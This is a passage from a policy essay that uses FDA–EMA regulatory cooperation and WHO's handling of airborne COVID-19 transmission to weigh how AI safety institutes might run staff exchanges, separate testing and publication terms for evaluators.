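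EMA's *Cluster activities* describes groups of regulators, called clusters, that meet every one to six months. Some include Canadian, Japanese or Swiss regulators. The clusters discuss trial design, draft guidance and particular medicines, and many aim to bring the agencies' approaches closer together. The statisticians' cluster also has the task of understanding why agencies hold different opinions, a task that none of the agreements between AI institutes mentions.

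In June 2009 the FDA and EMA (then abbreviated EMEA) named two officials for their first permanent staff exchange, as Finn reported in *US and EMEA name officers participating in staff exchange programme*. A full-time FDA liaison now works inside EMA in Amsterdam, and the FDA hosts an EMA liaison in return, according to the FDA's *Europe Office*. Each liaison represents the home agency, so neither is a secondee. In Slawecki's *EMA/FDA Question Time*, Sandra Kweder, then the FDA's liaison, said her job was to explain the FDA to Europe. When the agencies reach different conclusions, they discuss why.

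The agencies also run fellowships, which are visits of two to three weeks. EMA's *Fellowships* credits them with improving each agency's understanding of the other's practices and helping them accept each other's factory inspections. But EMA helps run the scheme it is judging, and nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the visits. Short visits can still be useful, since the Glasgow physicists learned a good deal about sapphire from visits of only a week.

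Regulators evidently think such postings are worthwhile. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that it and the British medicines regulator would each place an official in the other's headquarters. The agencies expect the officials to help with policy on subjects including medical devices, artificial intelligence and rare diseases.

### From watching audits to trusting inspections

The clearest practical result of this cooperation is in factory inspections. The FDA and European inspectors both check that manufacturers make medicines properly, and they sometimes used to visit the same factory in the same year. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but never fully implemented the agreement. In 2012 Congress authorised the FDA to recognise foreign inspections if the agency found that the foreign authority could meet American requirements.

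The FDA then had to find out whether each European inspectorate was good enough. EU countries already audited one another, and from 2014 they let the FDA watch. In the first audit it observed, British and Norwegian auditors examined Sweden's inspectorate using 78 indicators from an international scheme for medicine inspectors. According to Abram and Abdoo's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*, American investigators also watched every inspectorate inspect a factory.

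After each audit by the European auditors, the FDA made its own assessment, examining inspection reports, training records, conflict-of-interest rules and other documents. European officials assessed the FDA in turn. In September 2015 they visited its offices and a laboratory and applied the criteria they used for EU countries, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017).

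The EU recognised the FDA's inspections in June 2017. The FDA recognised the first eight European countries that November and the last of the 28, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. The agreement has since grown. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) reports that the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities in May 2026. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on some FDA inspections in other parts of the world.

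FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) states that a foreign inspectorate can be "capable" without having procedures identical to the FDA's. It needs trained inspectors, enough resources, protection against conflicts of interest and the power to act on what it finds. AI institutes could judge each other in the same way, by watching each other's staff run tests and checking the records, without having to adopt the same tests. But they would need to agree on what counts as competence, and a list of indicators can have gaps. For example, if none of the 78 indicators used to assess the 28 inspectorates covered a certain kind of fraud, all 28 could pass and still be unable to detect it.

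Mutual recognition also removes some second inspections, so a fault that one inspector misses is more likely to go unnoticed. The FDA argues that it can use the time it saves to inspect riskier factories, which may well prevent more harm. Both the FDA and the EU have also kept the right to inspect anywhere at any time. Giving up some second checks to free time for riskier cases could also make sense for routine AI tests, but less so for a rare danger that could do enormous damage.

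### How often the agencies agree

Inspectors check whether a factory follows known rules. Deciding whether a new medicine works requires more judgement, and the agencies still do this separately. Kashoki and colleagues, a team of FDA and EMA officials, compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016.

Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the two agencies' first decisions differed in nine cases. In eight of them, the EMA approved the medicine and the FDA did not. After companies sent in more evidence or asked for another review, the agencies disagreed on only two medicines, a fertility drug and a treatment for muscular dystrophy. Agreement rose from just over 91% to 98%.

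The agencies disagreed mainly because they reached different conclusions about whether a medicine worked. The second most common reason was that they had reviewed different data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA tended to see additional trials or longer follow-up from the same trial. When the FDA approved a medicine at the second attempt, it had usually by then received the extra data that the EMA already had.

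EMA attributes the high rate of agreement to cooperation since 2003. When the study was announced, its head of human medicines evaluation called the agreement "the result of expanded investment in dialogue and cooperation". Elsewhere in the announcement, EMA wrote only that the joint working groups "may be contributing". This more cautious claim fits the evidence better, because the study was the agencies' first analysis of its kind and they had no earlier rate for comparison.

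The high percentages are also less impressive than they look, because regulators approve most applications. If two agencies each approved 95% of applications, chosen independently and at random, they would both approve about 90% and both reject 0.25%. They would therefore agree on more than 90% of applications without having learned anything from each other. AI institutes could produce similar figures if nearly every model passed their tests.

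Kashoki and colleagues compared only medicines that companies had submitted to both agencies. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counted all new medicines from 2013 to 2023. Both agencies approved 347, the FDA alone approved 185 and EMA alone approved 42. The 227 medicines that only one agency approved show how much a study of shared applications leaves out. They are not evidence of 227 disagreements, because many may reflect companies' choices about where to sell.

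Two agencies can also approve the same medicine for different reasons. The FDA gave 12 of the 25 cancer drugs in Kashoki's sample a faster, provisional form of approval, while EMA used its nearest equivalents for seven. *FDA first to global follow-on* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved through such a route and other regulators approved later. In 19 of its 28 decisions, EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. A count of approvals would record all 19 as agreement.

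### Learning, evidence or error?

The agencies agree much less about medicines at an early stage. Both offer extra help to companies developing treatments that look especially promising, and both use preliminary data to decide who gets it. *Considering Global Development?* (Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, 2022) compared 151 requests that companies made to both programmes between 2016 and 2020. Both agencies granted 42 of them and both turned down 51, counting withdrawn requests as turned down. They disagreed on the other 58.

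The agencies agreed in 62% of cases, only moderately more often than they would have by chance. On average each agency granted just under half of the requests, so two agencies choosing at random at those rates would have agreed about half the time.

This table gives the reasons for the 58 disagreements.

| Main reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different readings of the same data | 34 |
| Different rules for the two programmes | 13 |
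| Different data | 7 |
| Different treatments already available in the two regions | 4 |

Hanaizi and colleagues had access to both agencies' internal files but found no pattern that explained the 34 cases. Seven were cancer treatments, all of which the FDA approved and the EMA rejected. With so few cases this could be chance, but it looks more like the agencies wanted different amounts of evidence.

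The same two agencies made both sets of decisions, in overlapping years and with the same liaison officials. EMA says the fellowships helped to set up quarterly discussions about these two programmes. If contact alone made the agencies agree, they should have agreed more often on the early requests too. The strength of the evidence is a better explanation for the gap, although the two programmes also have different rules. Kadam also reports 95% agreement on applications for generic medicines from 2017 to 2020, which fits this explanation because a generic copies an existing drug, giving regulators a fairly clear standard to judge it against.

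AI evaluators are often in the position of a regulator with preliminary data. For example, nobody can yet say exactly how Kimi K3's results in the simulated network attack translate into real harm. The health agencies' record suggests that two AI institutes could be in close contact and still interpret such evidence differently.

Shared error is harder to rule out. If both agencies relied on the same badly designed trial, they would both approve the medicine, and Kashoki and colleagues would count their agreement as a success. Only later evidence about patients could expose the mistake. Disagreement doesn't always mean that one agency is wrong, either. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* argues that how much uncertainty to accept is a matter of preference, not science. One agency may worry more about denying dying patients a useful drug, and the other about giving them a useless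 one.

### Three medicines and separate decisions

Ataluren, sold as Translarna, was the muscular dystrophy drug on which the agencies still disagreed in Kashoki's study. The EU gave it a conditional authorisation in 2014, partly because patients had few other treatments, and required the company to run further trials to confirm the benefit. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna misses European regulatory hurdle again* (2024) reports that two later trials missed their goals, though one subgroup in the first appeared to respond.

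In September 2023, EMA's committee recommended ending the drug's authorisation, and it confirmed this in January 2024. EMA's *Translarna* reports that the drug's effectiveness was still unconfirmed after a further re-examination. Later trials exposed the problem, and Europe would have had their results even if the FDA had agreed with EMA in 2014, although the FDA's earlier refusal looks wise in hindsight. The drug may still have helped some patients, since unconfirmed effectiveness doesn't prove that it had no effect.

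The thalidomide case is the most famous argument for agencies deciding separately. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it went on sale in dozens of countries, where pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. By the time the company withdrew thalidomide in Germany in November 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States had far fewer cases, mostly from samples that doctors had handed out. If the FDA had treated approval abroad as sufficient, many more American children would have been harmed.

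However, Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects. One of her main concerns was nerve damage, which a British doctor had reported, and doctors in Germany and Australia raised the alarm about babies. She made her decision separately, but it benefited from foreign evidence. That is a reason to exchange information and to avoid automatically adopting another country's verdict. One case also can't show that a slower regulator saves more lives overall, because patients may die waiting for a good medicine, and those deaths are much harder to count.

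In 2021 the agencies disagreed about aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. One of two nearly identical large trials had suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other had not. In June the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain, and the agency thought this reduction was reasonably likely to help patients. In December EMA's committee recommended refusal. It did not think the trials showed that clearing amyloid led to a real improvement, and it was concerned about swelling and bleeding in the brain.

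FDA and EMA neuroscience specialists had been meeting monthly since 2018, but the EMA still refused a drug that the FDA had just approved. The agencies might have disagreed more sharply without the meetings, or the meetings might have made no difference. The company gave up on the drug in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm whether it helped, so the case doesn't show which agency was right either.

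### An expert group and the air

The FDA and EMA each have their own reviewers. When COVID-19 appeared, many governments relied on WHO alone for advice, and WHO was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air.

The dispute was about the size and behaviour of the particles that infected people exhale. Large droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two, so people can protect themselves by keeping their distance and washing their hands. Aerosols are small enough to float and build up in a closed room, which makes ventilation and well-fitting masks more important. On 28 March 2020 WHO tweeted that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* notes that WHO called claims of airborne transmission misinformation, except in the case of certain medical procedures.

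Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, studied the group of infection control experts that advised WHO. Most were hospital doctors who specialised in infectious diseases. They gave most weight to randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, and were reluctant to consider other kinds of evidence. Trials are good for testing drugs, but physicists and engineers study floating particles with air samples, measurements and models. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* similarly criticises the group for engaging too little with evidence about how the COVID-19 virus physically moves.

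On 6 July 2020, more than 230 scientists published an open letter arguing that people could catch the virus from particles carried well beyond close range. The scientists came from 32 countries, according to a news report quoted in *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*. Three days after the letter, WHO published a scientific brief that acknowledged studies of aerosols but found them flawed, and concluded that nobody had demonstrated this kind of spread.

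Members of the expert group then defended the droplet theory in their own article. According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, its direct support for the theory was one family, one hospital patient and one flight on which nobody had caught the virus. Critics replied that the members had treated a lack of evidence for airborne spread as evidence against it. WHO also argued in some documents that droplets must be responsible because most infections happened at close range. But aerosols would produce the same pattern, because they are most concentrated near the person breathing them out.

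The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made the same argument in October 2020. British guidance also followed WHO's position closely. A minister who saw three public health bodies agree might have counted three separate findings, when the bodies were partly repeating one another. Assaad's simulated groups went wrong in much the same way.

Japan was an exception. Its government avoided firm statements about how the virus spread, examined clusters of cases and acted early on the possibility of airborne transmission. It had few deaths compared with Western countries, but more than neighbours such as Taiwan. Japan also traced contacts thoroughly and controlled its borders strictly, so its results do not prove that its view of transmission saved lives. Its example shows only that a government could reach a different conclusion from the early evidence.

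In Quebec, nurses took their demand for masks that filter aerosols to a labour tribunal. The provincial public health institute maintained that ordinary medical masks were enough. After a public hearing, the tribunal found for the nurses in March 2021 and criticised the institute's expert for making fallacious arguments. More than a hundred health professionals, mostly from infectious disease backgrounds, still disputed the science in the ruling.

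### Why WHO was slow

Greenhalgh and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to status. Senior infection specialists decided what counted as good evidence, and WHO and national agencies kept aerosol scientists off the key committees. The droplet theory was also convenient because it led to simple advice that people could follow by themselves, avoided alarming them about the air they breathed, and made a worldwide shortage of protective equipment less urgent.

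This explanation is plausible, but the three researchers had already argued for airborne spread elsewhere. They chose public documents that helped build the story and did not interview members of the expert group, so they had to infer motives. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* offers a less personal explanation, that scientific disciplines differ over how to evaluate evidence. It favours precaution, which would have meant acting on the possibility of airborne spread before anyone had proved it.

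Ford, Hurwitz and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for WHO, give the agency's side in *Evolution of WHO COVID-19 mask guidelines amid intense demands for rapid advice*. They point out that nobody knew at first which route of infection mattered most, and that early studies varied greatly in quality. WHO based its first advice on related viruses and had revised its mask guidelines 21 times by October 2023. Scientists in different fields also used the word "airborne" differently, which may have made the disagreement look larger than it was.

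These are fair points about early 2020, but a weaker defence of the March tweet, because uncertainty was a reason to avoid a flat denial. Ford and colleagues also write that WHO and other agencies had recommended ventilation since January 2020. Greenhalgh and colleagues date WHO's recommendation to ventilate indoor spaces, alongside handwashing and distancing, to March 2021. Both could be right if the early advice was for hospitals and the later advice was for buildings in general.

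In June 2020 WHO set up a group of 33 people from 22 countries to develop its mask guidelines. It included engineers and workplace health specialists as well as doctors. Two months later, WHO brought in experts on ventilation and airborne particles because it recognised that it needed more perspectives on how the virus spread. WHO's critics and its own staff therefore agree that the original range of expertise was too narrow. This is probably the safest conclusion to draw from the dispute, since they disagree about so much else.

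No one has shown that staff exchanges spread the droplet theory. Health agencies could read WHO's guidance online, and many of their specialists had similar training. WHO's staff also kept in regular contact with other agencies, including the American one, partly to keep their advice consistent. They showed the mask group what those agencies recommended, but Ford and colleagues say the group still made its own decisions.

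The make-up of WHO's expert group suggests that AI institutes should consider the disciplines of the staff they exchange. A virologist or someone who defends hospital networks, even from a nearby office, could add more to a team than another machine learning engineer, but only if the host were willing to count their kind of evidence. In November 2021 WHO convened experts from several disciplines to agree on terms for the dispute. They eventually dropped the strict division between droplets and aerosols and agreed to speak of "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes.

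## Which terms of exchange preserve independent judgement?

The FDA and EMA have exchanged liaison officials and confidential files for years, yet each agency still has its own reviewers and makes its own decisions. The agreements between AI institutes leave open whether their exchanges would work the same way. Officials who draft the terms will have to decide how long experts stay, where they go, what they work on and what obligations they have to each institute afterwards. Nobody has compared different terms for AI evaluators, so the arguments draw on other fields and on the recent experience of outside evaluators inside AI companies.

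### How long to stay

A long posting gives a visitor time to learn skills that the host's staff cannot write down, and it justifies the trouble of moving house and getting a security clearance. But secondees to the European Commission felt strongly attached to their departments while they worked there, and in March's simulation newcomers were useful only while they still disagreed with the organisation. AI testing also changes so fast that someone who stayed for two years would return knowing little about their home institute's current methods.

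A few months is probably a sensible length to start with, and companies that host outside evaluators have chosen similar terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month one.

The host could ask its visitor to spend the first fortnight writing down everything that looks odd or wrong, before anyone explains the reasons for it. Many of these points will be misunderstandings, which are quick to clear up. A week-long return visit some months later would also help, since the Glasgow physicists got their high sapphire readings only when the Moscow scientist came back.

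### Running tests or designing them

A visitor who only runs the host's tests will learn how the tests work and may find bugs. This does little to make the two institutes worry about the same dangers, but it gives the visitor no say if a test measures the wrong thing. In the distinction Adan and colleagues draw, Kenya could add tasks to a joint test without controlling how they were scored, and a visitor could end up in the same position.

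Visitors who help choose the host's next tests can point out dangers the host has overlooked. But both institutes may then plan the same tests for the following year and neglect the same subjects.

As a compromise, the visitor could run one of the home institute's tests on the host's computers, using the home institute's scoring. The host would see a different method applied to a model it already knew, without having to adopt that method. METR has a similar freedom at OpenAI. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within one training run that OpenAI has selected. A host institute that always picked the model would limit its visitor in the same way.

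### Who sends and who receives

Sending experts from new institutes to UK AISI would train the most people quickly, but it would strain small institutes more than large ones. An institute with ten testers loses a tenth of its capacity when one leaves for six months, while an institute with 200 loses 0.5%.

In a two-way exchange, the small institute gets someone in return, but this experienced visitor may spend the whole stay teaching and learn none of the institute's own methods. Giving the visitor a specific question to answer would help prevent this. A British expert in Singapore, for example, could find out which faults UK AISI misses by testing models but Singapore catches by testing whole applications.

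The choice between one central host and several is harder. A central host has the most experience and can compare visitors from many places. Exchanges between, say, Canada and Australia would let institutes share ideas without going through London, and the simulations of nearly separate groups suggest that a few such links are enough. But two new institutes have less to teach each other and could easily confirm each other's mistakes. It may be best for experts to learn the basics at an established institute and later do a posting somewhere that works differently.

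### When Britain lost access to American models

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

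*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change.

The usual figure of 17 days is the time between those two press reports. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second such case in a month. Some American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while British testers could not examine it.

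An institute that relied on UK AISI for findings about new American models would have been cut off too, though it had no part in the dispute. Adding a second partner would only partly solve this. Japan or Singapore could supply methods and staff, but Washington could ask companies to withhold models from them as well. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in August that companies needed government approval for their early-access partners, although the White House called participation voluntary.

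Skilled staff are a better safeguard. They can test openly available models without anyone's permission, and closed ones once the public can use them. An institute that had only ever received its partner's conclusions would have no such skills to rely on. This is a good argument for exchanging people as well as reports.

Such a dispute could also affect visitors. Semafor reported in June that the administration was blocking foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems. A British expert working at CAISI at the time would presumably have had to stop testing them. An exchange agreement could specify what work visitors would continue and which results they could keep if they lost access.

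### Testing alone, then comparing

The November 2024 exercise exposed the fault in Singapore's score because three institutes had set up the same test separately. An exchange could keep that advantage if each institute tested a model separately before visiting staff compared the results. Two invented institutes can illustrate this: Belmont, whose staff read every log, and Arden, which has better tools but relies on a judge model.

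1. Each institute writes down what it will test, how, and which results would worry it. It sends the other a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. Neither can read the other's plan yet, but both can later prove that theirs did not change.
2. Each tests the model without discussing it with the other, and records its method, result and logs. Belmont finds that the model solved 20 of 100 tasks, and Arden reports 45.
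3. They exchange their plans, results and logs at the same moment, so that neither can adjust its answer to match.
4. A visitor from each institute goes to the other. The visitors score each other's logs by their home institute's method and look for the causes of any differences.
5. The institutes publish their first results as well as any corrections, and explain what changed. If they still disagree, they say so.
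6. They decide which methods to share, and each keeps at least one that it does not.

The fourth step might produce these results:

| | Belmont's staff read the logs | Arden's judge model scores the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Belmont's default settings | 20 | 18 |
| Arden's tools and ten attempts | 55 | 45 |

Arden's tools and extra attempts make a larger difference than the scoring method. Nobody could have worked this out from the two original scores. The visitors could also finish the comparison after losing access to the model, because they don't need to run it again.

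Both institutes would now be tempted to combine Arden's tools with Belmont's log reading and drop everything else. That would be the best method for this model, but any flaw in it would then affect both institutes. The sixth step is meant to prevent this.

Suppose the shared method misses 10% of dangers. Two institutes that use nothing else will both miss the same 10%. If each institute also uses a method of its own that misses half of them, and the three methods fail independently, the institutes together miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Even a poor method can be worth keeping, provided the institute uses it on the same dangers as the shared one.

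Real methods would do worse than this, because their failures are rarely independent. Colleagues abroad also can't check a private method for mistakes, though an outside body could.

Testing alone also has disadvantages. An institute may waste weeks on a bug that a visitor would have spotted in an hour, and a new institute may learn more by working beside experienced testers from the start. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. An institute that finds a serious danger should warn the other immediately, even though this spoils the comparison.

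### What the protocol would cost

Computing may be a small part of the cost. The ten attempts that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 could together use at most a billion tokens, which would cost up to $5,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Repeating them at a second institute would double that amount, and a full set of tests would cost many times more.

Staff are likely to be the larger expense. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's recent assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so this is only a rough guide to the staff time needed to test a model. If both institutes needed that much, they would use about 55 person-weeks in total. Two visitors comparing results for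 a fortnight would add four more, while one shared test would need about half the total.

The two tests can run at the same time, so the main delay is the fortnight of comparison. Access is harder to arrange, because both institutes need the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched off, and the company has to support two teams. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may not agree to this often. The institutes could reserve the protocol for one or two especially worrying models a year and use shared tests for the rest.

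### Secrets and clearances

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the two institutes could safely give the rest of the Network. The framework asks whether information contains company secrets, and whether a leak could help someone to misuse AI or build more powerful systems. The answers put information into three groups:

- Share by default: lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, and testing software such as Inspect.
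- Decide case by case: detailed evaluation methods, early research, risk forecasts, and test results once a model is on the market.
- Withhold by default: test results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' technical secrets, and reports of cyberattacks on them. The two institutes might still share these with particular allies.

Standards and software are the safest to share if leaks are the only concern, but they are the most likely to make institutes alike. Elicitation, which a visitor is best placed to teach, belongs in the middle group because criminals could use the same techniques. Thurnherr mentions that too much sharing could produce a research monoculture, or make a shared strategy hard to correct later, but leaves both risks out of the framework. Institutes could add a question to it about whether sharing something would remove an independent check.

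The framework also affects when visitors can compare results. Close allies might compare them before a model is released, while other institutes would have to wait until after. By then, the public could already be using a model with a danger that an earlier comparison would have revealed.

Thurnherr points out that companies can respond to leaks by telling an institute such as UK AISI less, unless the law compels them to share. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

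Classified work is harder still, because a visitor without clearance might see only part of a test and underrate a method whose best results were secret. The host could at least state in writing that it had left something out. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia already share intelligence through Five Eyes, so exchanges among them would probably be easiest to arrange, but they would bring less variety than exchanges with Japan, Kenya or Singapore.

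### What a visitor may publish

Outside evaluators have had to negotiate similar limits with AI companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six METR staff can publish their findings without a company veto.

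In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

| | METR's first assessment at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
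|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can ask to remove | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether the company removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which access the company refused, and how the limits affected the conclusions | How the removals affected the conclusions |

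OpenAI also has the right to approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms have already mattered at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers what kind of evidence was missing.

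Close access did not stop METR from disagreeing with its host either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This shows that evaluators can work inside a company and still disagree with it publicly, though one case doesn't show how often they keep quiet.

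Readers still can't check the evidence they haven't seen, and Anthropic refused to provide it when a British parliamentary committee asked about it. In the company's letter of reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

AI institutes have less commercial reason to hide findings, but a host might still not want it known that a visitor had found a fault in its judge model. The rule against removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable would help, as would the right to describe what is missing, which needn't reveal any secrets. Transluce will also give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For two institutes, the equivalent could be a small group of officials cleared by both governments.

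A host that allows only its own computers and software reduces the risk of leaks, but may prevent visitors from trying other methods. Transluce works on devices supplied by OpenAI but has negotiated the right to use some of its own tools and tests.

### Pay and scarce experts

If AI institutes followed the Commission's rules, the home institute would keep paying the visitor. A home institute with low salaries might need the host to cover much of the visitor's cost of living in London or Washington. But if the host pays the visitor directly, the visitor has more reason to please it. The host could instead pay the home institute, which would then pay the visitor.

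The larger risk for a small institute is that its expert doesn't come back. The host may offer a better job, and so may an AI company or a well-funded non-profit such as METR, which by August 2026 had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A requirement to return for a year or two would protect the home institute, but might discourage the best candidates from applying. The host could instead promise not to recruit its visitors for a year after they leave. OpenAI's rules for outside assessors include cooling-off periods, although those exist to deal with conflicts of interest.

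A promise from the host wouldn't stop companies from recruiting the same people. Small institutes could therefore send two people for shorter periods, or have a colleague at home learn each technique by video as the visitor learns it. Either option would interrupt more people's work, but the institute would be less likely to lose a skill when one person resigned.

### Duties on return

Many employers of Commission secondees ignored their expertise when they returned. An institute would find it harder to ignore its returning expert if the expert had to write a report. The report should cover what the host did badly as well as what it did well, though this may make the host less open with the visitor. The host could check the report for secrets before the visitor left, but under the rule that Apollo Research negotiated, it could not remove criticism.

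Returning experts should probably not decide alone whether their institute adopts the host's methods. They understand those methods best, but they have spent months defending or criticising them and may want their time abroad to look worthwhile. The home institute could have the expert run the host's method on one model while a colleague who stayed at home runs the institute's existing method on the same model, then ask a third person to compare the results. That would take the expert a few weeks, which the institute should set aside before the posting begins.
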